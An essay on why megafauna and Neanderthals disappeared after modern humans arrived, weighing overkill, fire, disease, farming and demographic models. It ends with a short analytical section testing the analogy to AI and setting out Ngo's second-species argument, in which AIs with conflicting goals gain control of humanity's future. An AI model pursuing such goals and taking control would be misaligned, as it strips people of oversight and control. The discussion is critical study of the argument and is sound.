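Naive prey are animals with no evolved or learned wariness of human hunters. Hunting an animal that doesn't run away takes little time and involves little danger, so a small number of people can kill a large share of the population. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa* mentions this inexperience and the birds' slow breeding as reasons moa disappeared so fast.

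Brook and Bowman (2002), in *Explaining the Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions*, showed that models of rapid overkill were highly sensitive to their often unstated assumptions about how naive the animals were. Extinction follows readily if the animals stay easy to kill throughout, but they may hold out if survivors quickly learn to avoid hunters, because each kill then takes more work. Nobody can now measure how wary mammoths were of unfamiliar humans.

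Johnson thinks the animals' naivety about human hunters mattered little. Northern Eurasia's animals had long experience of earlier humans who could hunt large mammals, yet slow breeders there were at least as likely to die out as those in Australia and the Americas. Northern Eurasia lost fewer large species because more of them bred quickly. Johnson adds that the big cats followed the same pattern, even though they could defend themselves.

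The point about cats is weak, because cats could have starved when their prey disappeared. The point about Eurasia is stronger, but it concerns only which species died out, not how quickly. Mammoths survived for tens of thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* reached northern Eurasia, whereas moa lasted about two centuries. Wariness could have greatly slowed the Eurasian losses without preventing them.

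Alroy suggested that moose, elk and bison survived in North America partly because they had evolved alongside people and had more ways of avoiding them. These animals also had wide ranges and could move into Canada as the ice melted, so their survival isn't clear evidence for either explanation.

### Objections to the models

Nielsen mainly objects that Alroy's human population grew about a hundred times faster than prehistoric populations normally did. Human numbers did grow very slowly over tens of thousands of years, but that average includes long periods when people had already filled the land they lived on. Settlers in an empty continent can multiply much faster. Surovell's 1% a year comes from recent foraging peoples. At a hundredth of that rate, Surovell's 100 settlers would have needed about 45,000 years to become numerous enough to kill prey faster than it could reproduce, and people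 filled the Americas in far less time.

The growth rate affects how quickly the prey die out more than whether they do. When Surovell raised it from 1% to 3.5% a year, the prey died out in 170 years instead of 514. Surovell also varied the kill rate and the prey's numbers and breeding, and 99.1% of the 10,000 combinations ended in extinction.

Such a high figure is also a weakness of the model. If hunting nearly always wipes out its prey within centuries, it is hard to explain why elephants and rhinoceroses still live in Asia, or why several continents kept some of their large animals for thousands of years after people arrived. The few simulated prey that survived were numerous, bred quickly, and faced few people, who killed little. Elephants and other real survivors breed slowly, so if the model is right, they must have met few hunters or been hard to reach. Johnson's forest-dwelling survivors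 fit that explanation, and Surovell acknowledges that the model has no geography, so its animals have nowhere to hide.

Slow breeding also explains when species died out less well than it explains which ones did. Among the Australian species that Bradshaw and colleagues simulated, the most vulnerable did not disappear first.

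## What harm did people do without hunting?

A species that can barely replace its own losses is at risk from any extra deaths, whether or not hunters cause them. People also brought fire, livestock, rats and disease to new places, and all of these could kill animals that nobody was hunting. Losing the largest species could also endanger the many others that depended on them.

### Fire

Foragers burn vegetation to hunt, to encourage useful plants and to clear paths. Repeated burning can turn woodland into grass or scrub, which changes what animals can eat there.

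Nikulina, Zapolska and colleagues (2025), in *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe*, simulated European vegetation in two warm periods before farming: about 130,000 to 116,000 years ago, when Neanderthals lived there, and the early Holocene, when modern humans foraged there. The simulation could not reproduce the vegetation recorded by ancient pollen with climate, natural fires and grazing alone, but it came close when people also lit fires. Because the team searched for settings that would match the pollen, the result shows only that burning could explain the mismatch.

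Neanderthals and the later foragers affected areas of similar size around their camps. Yet Europe's straight-tusked elephant survived until about 40,000 years ago (Owen-Smith 2024, *Megaherbivores*), more than 70,000 years after the earlier period ended, so burning on that scale was evidently not enough to wipe it out. Some burning even makes later wildfires less destructive. *Climate, vegetation, people* describes how Indigenous Australians burned early in the dry season for this purpose, and notes that researchers disagree about how much early people changed the pattern of fires.

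### Rancho La Brea

The best-dated case for fire comes from the tar pits at Rancho La Brea, in Los Angeles, where natural asphalt trapped animals and preserved their bones. In *Pre–Younger Dryas megafaunal extirpation at Rancho La Brea*, O'Keefe, Dunn and colleagues (2023) dated 172 animals that died there between 15,600 and 10,000 years ago. They belonged to eight species: a sabre-toothed cat, the dire wolf, the American lion, a bison, a horse, a camel, a ground sloth and the coyote.

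The youngest sloth fossil is about 13,800 years old and the youngest camel fossil about 13,700. The youngest fossils of the other five extinct species date to between 13,140 and 13,020 years ago, too close together to show which species disappeared first. By about 12,900 years ago only the coyote was left. The others had almost certainly disappeared before the Younger Dryas began, so its cold didn't kill them. Coyotes kept getting stuck in later centuries, which shows that the pits could still trap large mammals if any came.

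Mud from Lake Elsinore, about 100 km away, records how the landscape changed. The climate warmed by 5.6°C between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, and the lake became saltier as water evaporated. About 13,200 years ago, the rate at which charcoal settled in the lake rose thirtyfold. It stayed very high for about 300 years, while grass and chaparral, a scrub that tolerates fire, replaced oak and juniper. The lake's 33,000-year record contains nothing else like this, although it includes earlier droughts.

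That is the main reason for suspecting people. O'Keefe and colleagues think that warming and drought made the land flammable, that a long decline in plant-eaters left more vegetation to burn, and that a growing human population then started the fires. They tested this with a statistical model that checks whether changes in one record predict later changes in another. Human numbers were the strongest predictor of charcoal, though warming and drying also predicted more of it. Human numbers also predicted falling numbers of plant-eaters, and the model fitted much better when it included people.

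However, the model moved in steps of about 43 years, and the researchers say that fire probably affected the plant-eaters too quickly for the model to detect. The evidence linking the fires to the animals' deaths is therefore mostly that they happened at the same time. The human numbers are also an estimate for most of North America, based on dated archaeological sites, and are weak evidence of who was near Los Angeles. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open what started the fires.

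California's oldest known human remains are about 12,890 years old, some 300 years younger than the jump in charcoal. This gap is a minor problem, because Surovell concludes that the first settlers of a region could easily leave no trace for centuries, though probably not for millennia. A bigger problem is that plant-eaters at La Brea had been declining since about 14,100 years ago. Fire may explain why the last ones disappeared so abruptly, but not the 900 years of decline before the jump in charcoal.

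The last known pygmy mammoth on an island off the Californian coast lived about 12,700 years ago, and people had reached the island by about 12,900 years ago. *Diets and environments of late pleistocene pygmy and Columbian mammoths* says there is no evidence that anyone hunted the mammoths. But the sea was also flooding the island's lowlands, so we can't confidently attribute their extinction to people.

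### Rats and disease

Ships also carry animals by accident. In 1918 black rats got ashore from a grounded steamer on Lord Howe Island, east of Australia, and five kinds of native bird were extinct within about a decade. Rats eat eggs and chicks, and the island's birds had no experience of rats.

Rats can also carry disease. In 1887, collectors found that native rats were abundant on Christmas Island, a then uninhabited island in the Indian Ocean. Phosphate miners settled there in the 1890s, and black rats probably arrived on a ship in 1899. People soon saw sick native rats crawling along the footpaths, and by 1908 both native species were gone. Herbert Durham, a visiting parasitologist, blamed trypanosomes, single-celled blood parasites that fleas on the black rats could have carried.

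A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA (*Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, 2008). They found it in four black rats and two native rats. Three native rats collected before 1899 showed no trace of it. Most black rats survive the infection, so they could have spread it to native rats that had no resistance.

The sample is tiny. The team could repeat the result for only one of the two infected native rats, and the three early specimens all belonged to the other native species. But disease, unlike competition, explains why the island's native shrew was still alive in 1985. The shrew probably couldn't catch a rat parasite, although black rats could have eaten it or taken its food. More Than Dodo's *Presenting… Christmas Island* adds that a flea that lived on the native rats died out with them.

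Ross MacPhee, who worked on the Christmas Island study, had earlier proposed that disease also killed the large animals of the Americas. Under this "hyperdisease" hypothesis, the first Americans unknowingly brought an extremely lethal infection with them (Wong, *Interview with Ross MacPhee*). Lyons (2004) tested the idea using West Nile virus, then spreading through North American birds. The virus did infect larger birds more often, but body size mattered much less than it had in the mammal extinctions.

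Evidence from one bird virus doesn't rule out every possible disease. But a disease that caused these extinctions would have had to kill mammoths, horses and ground sloths while sparing most small mammals, and nobody has identified an infection that could do this. The Christmas Island parasite apparently didn't even spread from rats to shrews.

### Madagascar's farmers and herders

Madagascar lost its giant lemurs, hippos, giant tortoises and elephant birds within the last 2,000 years or so. Researchers disagree about how long people had lived there by then. Estimates of when they first arrived range from more than 10,000 years ago to little more than 1,000 years ago.

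The earliest estimate comes from cut marks on bones, which critics attribute to natural damage or careless modern digging. Stone tools also come from Lakaton'i Anja, a rock shelter in the far north, where luminescence dating puts the lowest layers at over 4,000 years old. Critics object that charcoal from some layers gives conflicting ages. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* replies that the charcoal has probably moved, because the tools' ages run in the right order from bottom to top and the charcoal's don't. In the south-west, a careful excavation found hippo bones with chop marks much like the disputed ones, and new dates put some of the disputed bones at about 3,500 and 1,600 years old.

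Farming villages appeared in the north of the island about 1,300 years ago, when traders were crossing the Indian Ocean more often. The newcomers grew rice and brought cattle, sheep, goats and dogs. Populations of large animals crashed across the island between about 1,250 and 1,050 years ago. A separate estimate places both the extinctions and the arrival of domestic animals within the same 500-year period.

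The subsistence shift hypothesis attributes this to a change in how people lived. The early foragers hunted large animals but were too few to do much damage. Farmers and herders cleared and burned the forest, and their numbers grew. They also hunted more, because they no longer depended on wild animals and so had less reason to avoid killing too many.

The evidence for this is good in the wetter parts of the island. Stalagmites in Anjohibe Cave, in the north-west, preserve chemical traces of past rainfall and vegetation. They show that grass rapidly replaced trees around the cave between 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, although rainfall barely changed. Charcoal in most of the region's lakes increased only after farmers arrived. But hippos had disappeared from around Anjohibe about 1,000 years before the trees did, perhaps because small streams had dried up.

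Drought mattered more in the dry south-west. A severe drought lasted there from about 1,600 to 900 years ago, and trees and large animals had declined before farming spread. The drought could explain the early fall in dung-fungus spores that some researchers attributed to hunters. But the same species had survived droughts that were as bad or worse. They may have fared worse this time because herders with cattle and hunting dogs were using the few remaining sources of water. Dense collections of butchered bones found near water date from between 1,200 and 1,000 years ago.

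Laurie Godfrey, the review's lead author, helped propose the subsistence shift hypothesis. The review's rejection of overkill depends on an early date for the first people. If they came only shortly before the farmers, the animals collapsed soon after human arrival, and the effects of farming would be hard to separate from those of hunting. Tools and butchered bones from opposite ends of Madagascar make an arrival thousands of years earlier more likely, though the 10,000-year claim is much weaker. Surovell's conclusion that settlers don't go undetected for millennia counts against an early date, but it assumes a population that keeps growing, and the island's foragers may have stayed few or died out.

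Some animals survived for centuries after the crash. Nine extinct species have radiocarbon dates from the last thousand years, and the review accepts eyewitness reports of elephant birds in the seventeenth century and hippos in the twentieth. Those reports are weaker evidence than dated bones, but bones preserve poorly in the wetter regions, so the last survivors there may have left none that can be dated.

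### When the largest plant-eaters disappear

In *Pleistocene extinctions* (1987), the ecologist Norman Owen-Smith proposed the keystone herbivore hypothesis, which holds that killing off the very largest plant-eaters could wipe out many smaller ones. Lions rarely kill adult elephants or rhinoceroses, so food limits the numbers of these animals more than predators do, and they become common enough to reshape the vegetation. They make up 40–70% of the total weight of plant-eaters in African savannas where people haven't greatly reduced their numbers.

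Elephants break trees and open up woodland. White rhinoceroses and hippos crop tall grass into short, nutritious lawns where smaller grazers gather. In South Africa's Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, white rhinoceroses have turned tall grassland into a patchwork of lawns and longer grass. If hunters removed such animals, the trees would close in and the lawns would grow tall. Smaller plant-eaters would have less food and habitat, which would also make them easier to hunt, and their predators would then go hungry.

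Some evidence from eastern North America fits this hypothesis. Charcoal and hardwood pollen increase there only after the dung-fungus spores become scarce, so the animals declined before the vegetation changed.

The order in which species declined is harder to explain. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, the 2021 study that attributed North America's losses to cold, found that horses and sabre-toothed cats began their final decline while mammoth and mastodon numbers were rising. O'Keefe and colleagues' continental dates also suggest that the giants lasted longest. Only 25 reliable dates on extinct large animals fall within the Younger Dryas, and more than half are from mammoths, mastodons and their relatives. Losing the giants can't have started the decline of species that dwindled first, though it could have wiped out some of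 the survivors. Owen-Smith also says that the hypothesis doesn't apply to Australia, which had only one, rather minor, megaherbivore.

Knock-on losses are clearer among animals that depended directly on large mammals. Svenning and colleagues list a large vampire bat and Australia's only known vulture among the species lost. *After the mammoths* explains that large mammals also have more feeding links to other species than small ones do, so food webs lost more links than would be expected from the number of extinctions.

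Predators suffered too. The number of plant-eaters trapped in the tar at La Brea fell over the last thousand years or so before the extinction, but the number of trapped predators didn't fall until later. Hungry predators may have been coming to the tar for easy prey. Elin Whitney-Smith has suggested the opposite sequence, in which people killed the predators and the plant-eaters then multiplied until they ran out of food. The La Brea bones count against this, at least locally, because the plant-eaters declined first.

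### Why were large animals hit hardest?

The main argument against explaining the losses by indirect harm alone is that so few small animals died out. Fire, habitat loss and introduced species threaten animals of all sizes, and small species confined to one valley or island should be especially at risk. In another 2004 paper, Lyons concluded that people caused the prehistoric losses mainly through hunting and similar pressures, while habitat change and introduced species caused most extinctions in recent centuries. Hunting still threatens large mammals much more than small ones.

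Slow breeding is a partial reply, since it would have put large animals at the greatest risk even if fire or drought had killed the same share of every species. But it doesn't explain why almost no small specialists died out. If people had changed the habitat enough to wipe out most large animals on a continent, some small animals and plants that needed the old habitat should have died out too. Indirect harm probably added to the losses from hunting on the continents, and it may have been the larger cause only in some places.

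As human pressure grows, smaller animals come under threat too. Madagascar lost its largest lemurs first, but farming, forest clearance and hunting now threaten nearly all the smaller ones.

### Harm that nobody aimed at the animals

People also harm animals as a by-product of how they live. This harm doesn't require any interest in the victims, which is why it could also matter for AI. The Christmas Island miners wanted phosphate, and they could have caused the extinction of the native rats without ever noticing them. Hunters, by contrast, target particular animals for their meat, hides or ivory. They may turn to other prey when an animal becomes scarce, and an animal that learns to avoid people has a better chance of surviving.

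Harm of this kind also doesn't lessen as the animals become rare. A farmer who needs land will clear a forest whether it holds a thousand giant lemurs or ten. Being wary of people does little to protect an animal from losing its forest or catching a new parasite, and a ban on hunting would not have saved the Christmas Island rats.

People often hunted animals and harmed them in other ways at the same time. Malagasy herders killed wild animals and also took over their water and forest. If people did light the fires near La Brea, they may have been using them to hunt.

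## What happened to the other humans, and was intelligence the decisive advantage?

When modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) spread out of Africa, other kinds of human, all now extinct, already lived in Europe and Asia. Neanderthals had been there for hundreds of thousands of years. Denisovans, whom we know mostly from their DNA, lived farther east, and small-bodied humans lived on Flores.

Neanderthals left by far the most evidence. They made stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals, so they were closer to *Homo sapiens* in mind and way of life than any other species already present when *Homo sapiens* arrived. *Homo sapiens* was obviously far cleverer than mammoths, but much less obviously cleverer than Neanderthals.

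### The overlap in Europe

In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues dated remains from 40 sites between western Europe and Russia. They concluded that Neanderthals disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, according to Azvolinsky's *When the Neanderthals Disappeared*. *Homo sapiens* had reached Ilsenhöhle, a cave in Germany, by about 45,000 years ago. The magazine SAPIENS reports that, given this and other early dates, the two groups may have overlapped in Europe for up to 10,000 years.

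The overlap in any one place was shorter. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, estimated that the two species shared France and northern Spain for 1,400 to 2,900 years, or roughly 55 to 115 generations. Their estimate allows for the likelihood that the earliest and latest sites have not been found. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* gives at least 3,300 years for the upper Danube and hardly any overlap for northern Europe. These regional figures are less secure than dates on human bones because they depend on stone tool styles to identify the species.

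### Earlier arrivals that did not last

*Homo sapiens* had met Neanderthals long before this. Modern humans were in the Levant by about 120,000 years ago, and possibly more than 200,000 years ago, but those early lineages seem to have died out. Teeth and tools from Mandrin Cave in France suggest that modern humans stayed there for a while between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago. Neanderthals lived there again afterwards.

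Neanderthal DNA also contains evidence of early interbreeding with modern humans. Li, Comi and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, looked for stretches of the Neanderthal genome where the two inherited copies differed unusually often. Modern humans were more genetically diverse than Neanderthals, so interbreeding would produce such stretches. They estimated that modern humans had contributed 2.5% of the genome of a Neanderthal from Croatia and 3.7% of the genome of a Neanderthal from Siberia. Smithsonian Magazine's *Early Humans Migrated Out of Africa Several Times, DNA Study Suggests* dates this interbreeding to two periods, 250,000 to 200,000 and 120,000 to 100,000 years ago.

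Most of the Neanderthal DNA in living people came from later interbreeding, which *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) dates to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. So the two species had been in contact, on and off, for well over 100,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared, and Neanderthals held Europe for most of that time.

### Competition

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) compared archaeological sites with simulations of past climate and found that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar habitats. They would therefore often have wanted the same food.

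Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moving across Eurasia as the climate changed, competing for food and occasionally interbreeding. Timmermann could switch each process on or off. Abrupt climate swings seriously harmed Neanderthal populations in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction as a whole. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at getting scarce food.

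The model doesn't specify where that advantage came from. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, suggests better hunting techniques, more resistance to disease or higher fertility. Only the first has an obvious link to intelligence. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* also cites growing evidence that Neanderthals had flexible diets, complex technology and symbolic behaviour, which makes it harder to argue that they were simply less capable.

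### Chance and repeated migration

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. Their model starts with Neanderthal bands in Europe and modern human bands in Africa. At each step, one band, picked at random, dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region takes over its territory. A band's species doesn't affect its chance of dying out or being copied. Occasionally, a modern human band migrates to Europe.

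Most of these migrants leave no lasting descendants. If Europe has room for 100 bands, the descendants of a modern band that gains a territory have a 1% chance of eventually filling the continent, the same as any other band's. But migrants keep coming, and the chance that at least one band's descendants will take over rises to about 63% after 100 modern bands have gained a territory and about 95% after 300. If the modern bands in Europe die out, others arrive later, but nothing replaces the Neanderthals once they are gone. The model therefore always ends with the Neanderthals gone, and it also explains why the early arrivals failed.

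Kolodny and Feldman checked whether drift of this kind would be fast enough to fit the time the two species coexisted. They assumed an overlap of 12,000 years and a European population of 5,000 people in bands of 50. Drift was then fast enough if each territory changed hands at least about once in 500 years. An overlap of 5,000 years, which is closer to recent estimates, would raise the required rate to about once in 200 years, or about 12% per generation. That is within the 2–30% recorded for recent traditional societies, although those were mostly larger groups of settled farmers.

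The weakest part of Kolodny and Feldman's model is its assumption that Africa had the larger population and sent out more migrants than it received. Africa's population may have been larger simply because it had more habitable land. But if modern humans were more numerous because they got more food from the same land, they did have an advantage, and the model's starting population sizes already include it.

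### Small numbers

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled Neanderthal populations without *Homo sapiens*. Genetic studies put the Neanderthals' effective population size at only 3,000 to 3,900, and one estimate of the actual number of people is 5,000 to 70,000. The models used the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, which would normally let a population grow by about 0.8% a year, and then added inbreeding, Allee effects and random variation, all of which can harm small populations.

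Inbreeding alone was seldom fatal. It threatened only populations of about 50, if Neanderthals carried as many harmful genes as modern humans do. Allee effects were more dangerous. These are the difficulties that animals or people face when there are too few of them, such as finding a mate. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

0.33 × N/(N + A)

where N is the number of people and A is the strength of the effect. With a population of 1,000, all the simulations ended in extinction within 10,000 years once A reached 301. The share of women giving birth then falls from 33% to about 25%, so the average gap between births grows from three years to four.

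Average gaps between births among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, and Vaesen and colleagues conclude that extinction required nothing unusual. But the same range shows that a group can survive with births four years apart, presumably if fewer children die young. The model shows how strong Allee effects had to be to cause extinction, but nobody has measured how strong they were in Neanderthals.

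Timing is a bigger problem. Neanderthals had been few in number for several hundred thousand years, yet they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population will eventually die out by chance. They also suggest that modern humans hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. The second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the timing.

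The 2025 preprint *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* describes a simulation of Europe between 55,000 and 30,000 years ago. In the simulation, the arrival of *Homo sapiens* made Neanderthal extinction more likely, even when the newcomers had no advantage. Changes in how many people the land could feed did not explain the extinction across the continent. In both species, a population's stability depended mainly on how well its groups were connected.

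Some late Neanderthals did have connections to distant groups. *Genomes of Europe's Last Neanderthals Analyzed* (Archaeology, 2026) reports that Marie Soressi and colleagues studied the genomes of 27 Neanderthals from France and Belgium who lived shortly before their species went extinct. The genome of one, from Les Cottés in France, showed links to populations outside western Europe.

### Absorption

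Many Neanderthals may have joined the modern human newcomers and left descendants among them. Li and colleagues found that modern human DNA in Neanderthal genomes had made the Neanderthals look more diverse, and so more numerous, than they were. Correcting for it lowers estimates of their population by about 20%. The team thinks the Neanderthals were dwindling and that modern humans eventually absorbed them. Joshua Akey, one of the researchers, says modern humans "demographically overwhelmed" them (Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*).

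Even a small, steady flow of modern humans into Neanderthal groups could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal ancestry, given enough time. If 1% of the parents in every Neanderthal generation were modern humans, and a generation lasted 25 years, only about 2% of the original ancestry would remain after 10,000 years. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) developed a more detailed model in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, with small groups of immigrants repeatedly arriving from a much larger population. In their model, Neanderthal ancestry almost vanished in 10,000 to 30,000 years, even though neither species had an advantage.

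The DNA evidence doesn't fit this idea well. The modern human ancestry that Li and colleagues found in Neanderthals dates from more than 100,000 years ago, and the late Neanderthals sequenced so far show almost no sign of more recent mixing. If modern humans had been joining Neanderthal groups during the Neanderthals' last 10,000 years, the late ones should have had many modern human ancestors. Neanderthals, or their children with modern humans, may instead have joined modern human groups, which would have left the remaining Neanderthal groups even smaller. Living people outside Africa have only about 2% Neanderthal DNA, so either there were few Neanderthals to absorb or most of them left no descendants.

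Newcomers can also take over a region but leave their descendants with mostly local genes. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, proposes that Neanderthals began this way. Their mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes are closer to those of modern humans than the rest of their genome is. Reich suggests that relatives of modern humans spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago, bringing Levallois technology, a way of shaping a stone core to produce flakes of a planned form. In his account, the newcomers were outnumbered at the front of the advance and had children with local people. Their mixed descendants then multiplied, moved on and had children with other local people, which further diluted the newcomers' genes.

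In Reich's simulation, the newcomers' descendants typically had more than half local ancestry after a hundred generations, and by the end only a small part of their ancestry came from the newcomers. Reich estimates that real Neanderthals had about 95% local ancestry. But the simulation matched both the mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosomes only if one of them gave its carriers an extra survival advantage of at least about 5%. Reich offers the simulation as proof that such a history is possible. If it happened, a way of making tools spread across Europe while most of the genes of the people who brought it disappeared.

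### Which explanation is best?

Each model shows that a particular cause could have led to the Neanderthals' disappearance, which is much easier than showing that it did. Kolodny and Feldman, and Vaesen and colleagues, present their models as null hypotheses, meaning simple explanations that other explanations must outperform. In *Not by demography alone*, Currie and Meneganzin (2022) object that population size can't be a separate explanation, because it depends on the environment and on competitors. They add that an explanation based on population size could still involve one species having an advantage over the other.

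This is a good objection, and it makes the explanations seem more compatible. Modern humans could have been slightly better at finding food, and so become numerous enough to fill each valley that a Neanderthal band left empty. The Neanderthals had survived several earlier swings in climate, so it is hard to believe that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had nothing to do with their disappearance. It is much less certain that individual modern humans were cleverer. Only Timmermann's model requires them to have had any advantage, and higher fertility would be enough.

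### Clever individuals or accumulated culture?

Even if modern humans were no cleverer than Neanderthals, both were much cleverer than their prey. In 2010 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they work out what causes what and use that knowledge to get past the defences of plants and animals. A mammoth's defences improved by natural selection over many generations, but a hunter could think of a new trap in an afternoon. Language allowed the hunter to share the idea with others with almost no effort.

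A year later the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied with the "cultural niche". They argued that nobody is clever enough to invent everything needed to live in the Arctic, or in most other places, so people survive by copying techniques that have improved over many generations, often without knowing why they work. One of their examples is John Franklin's British naval expedition, which got stuck in the ice near King William Island in the Arctic in the 1840s. The whole crew died, although Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. The sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit but lacked their knowledge of how to hunt seals, make clothing and build shelters. The example isn't perfect, because the expedition had 129 men and the Inuit lived there in much smaller groups.

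If culture matters this much, so does the number of people who can learn from one another. In 2004 Henrich published a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, and a few learners do better than their teacher. From one generation to the next, the group's average skill changes by about

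−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where N is the number of learners. A bigger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the original. If α is seven times β, the skill slowly disappears in groups smaller than about 600 people. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, the minimum is about 1,700.

By this reasoning, living in small, scattered groups could have left Neanderthals with simpler technology than modern humans, even if their brains were no worse. The evidence is mixed. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd found that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. But when Mark Collard and colleagues compared recent hunter-gatherers, they found that toolkits depended on how risky the environment was, not on population size.

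The two accounts have a lot in common, since Pinker also gives language and cooperation a large role, and copying a complicated technique takes intelligence. They differ most over how clever people would fare if they were few or isolated. On Pinker's account they should still do well, while on the cultural account they may do no better than their predecessors.

### What earlier humans did to large animals

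Eating very large animals is much older than *Homo sapiens*. *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)* (Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues, 2026) describes an elephant that early humans butchered 1.78 million years ago. It lay among 80 pieces of stone, most of them simple tools or waste from making them. The team found no cut marks on the elephant's bones, so the case for butchery depends on how closely the stones and bones cluster. They also found slightly later elephant bones elsewhere in the gorge that someone had broken while fresh. No living carnivore can break the thick limb bones of an adult elephant in that way.

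The team can't tell whether these people hunted elephants or found them dead. They argue that the butchery was more than occasional scavenging because it became widespread in the gorge as sites grew from 30–40 square metres to more than 1,000. They think the larger sites reflect larger groups of people. Either way, elephants survived in Africa for another 1.8 million years alongside humans who could eat them.

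Earlier humans may have done more harm to Africa's predators. In 2020 Søren Faurby and colleagues reported that large carnivores in eastern Africa died out faster as human brains grew and as forest gave way to more open country, while small carnivores were unaffected. They suggested that early humans stole the large carnivores' kills. But human brains grew over millions of years, so anything else that rose steadily over that period would also match the losses.

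The climatic explanation is stronger for the plant-eaters. In 2018 Tyler Faith and colleagues found that the variety of very large plant-eaters in eastern Africa began falling about 4.6 million years ago, long before anyone could have hunted them. The decline continued at much the same pace after humans began to butcher large animals. They attributed it to falling carbon dioxide and the spread of grassland, which would have hurt species that ate leaves and twigs. This weakens the idea, at least for the largest plant-eaters, that Africa's recent losses were mild because early humans had already killed off its vulnerable species.

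In Europe, Neanderthals and later foragers can be compared more directly. In their simulations, Nikulina and colleagues divided the continent into squares 10 km across and recorded what had last changed the vegetation in each. Neanderthals determined the main type of plant in 6% of the squares, while the modern human foragers of the early Holocene did so in 26% on average and 47% at most.

The difference doesn't necessarily mean that modern humans were more capable. The best-fitting simulations had similar numbers of human groups in both periods, with similar burning around their camps. But large animals ate much more of the vegetation in the Neanderthals' time, which often hid the effects of fire. The result is also different for how open the landscape was. Neanderthals determined this in 14% of squares, while people in the early Holocene determined it in at most 8%, since climate and large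 animals together account for 92%.

These figures are rough, because the pollen for the Neanderthal period covers fewer than a tenth as many squares, mostly in central Europe. If the figures are approximately right, people with the same habits can have a larger effect after the largest animals are gone.

### Why did it take so long?

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but most of the extinctions happened in the last 50,000 years. If the intelligence of individuals had been enough, the species should have expanded permanently and begun wiping out large animals much earlier. It had chances to, since groups reached the Levant and met Neanderthals more than once.

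Early members of our species were probably already as clever as people today. The ancestors of some living African peoples had largely separated from everyone else's by about 200,000 years ago, yet people from all populations learn languages and technical skills equally well. It is simpler to suppose that they inherited these abilities from before the split than that the abilities evolved later and spread everywhere. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported that the brain reached its present, rounder shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This could suggest that earlier people were less clever, but brain shape is a poor guide to ability.

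There is also little sign of a sudden leap in behaviour. Cardini cites work by Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will, who trace modern behaviour far back in Africa's past, and notes that nearly all the extinctions came before any radical change in how people lived. Tools improved gradually, and growing populations helped. This gradual change fits the cultural account better than it fits a late change in the brain. But slow accumulation could explain a delay of almost any length, so the match is weaker evidence for the cultural account than a correct prediction of the date would have been.

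Population estimates offer a partial test. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used genetic data to estimate how densely people lived in different regions. They estimated that when complex tools and ornaments became common in Europe, about 45,000 years ago, its population was roughly as dense as sub-Saharan Africa's had become by about 100,000 years ago, when similar objects were appearing there. The estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter, and the genetic methods behind them have many of the same faults as those used for animals.

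Intelligence was surely necessary, since no other kind of animal has spread so widely or exterminated so many large species, but it was not enough by itself. Russell's argument about AI starts from the premise that intelligence gives humans power over other species, but for most of their history modern humans were intelligent and had little of that power. They gained it as their numbers grew, their groups became better connected and their techniques improved.

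## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Intelligence alone didn't give early *Homo sapiens* power over other species, so AI systems could be more intelligent than people without displacing them. Anyone who argues that AI could displace people as people displaced large animals has to explain what else AI would need. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's two-line version of the argument, advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. This version assumes that AIs would have the power. Carlsmith likes the intuition but calls the logic "very far from airtight".

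### The second species argument

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo filled in the missing steps in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do well at a wide range of tasks, as people can. Ngo argued that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than humans at these things and don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

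Ngo thinks there is a significant chance that all four of these premises will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

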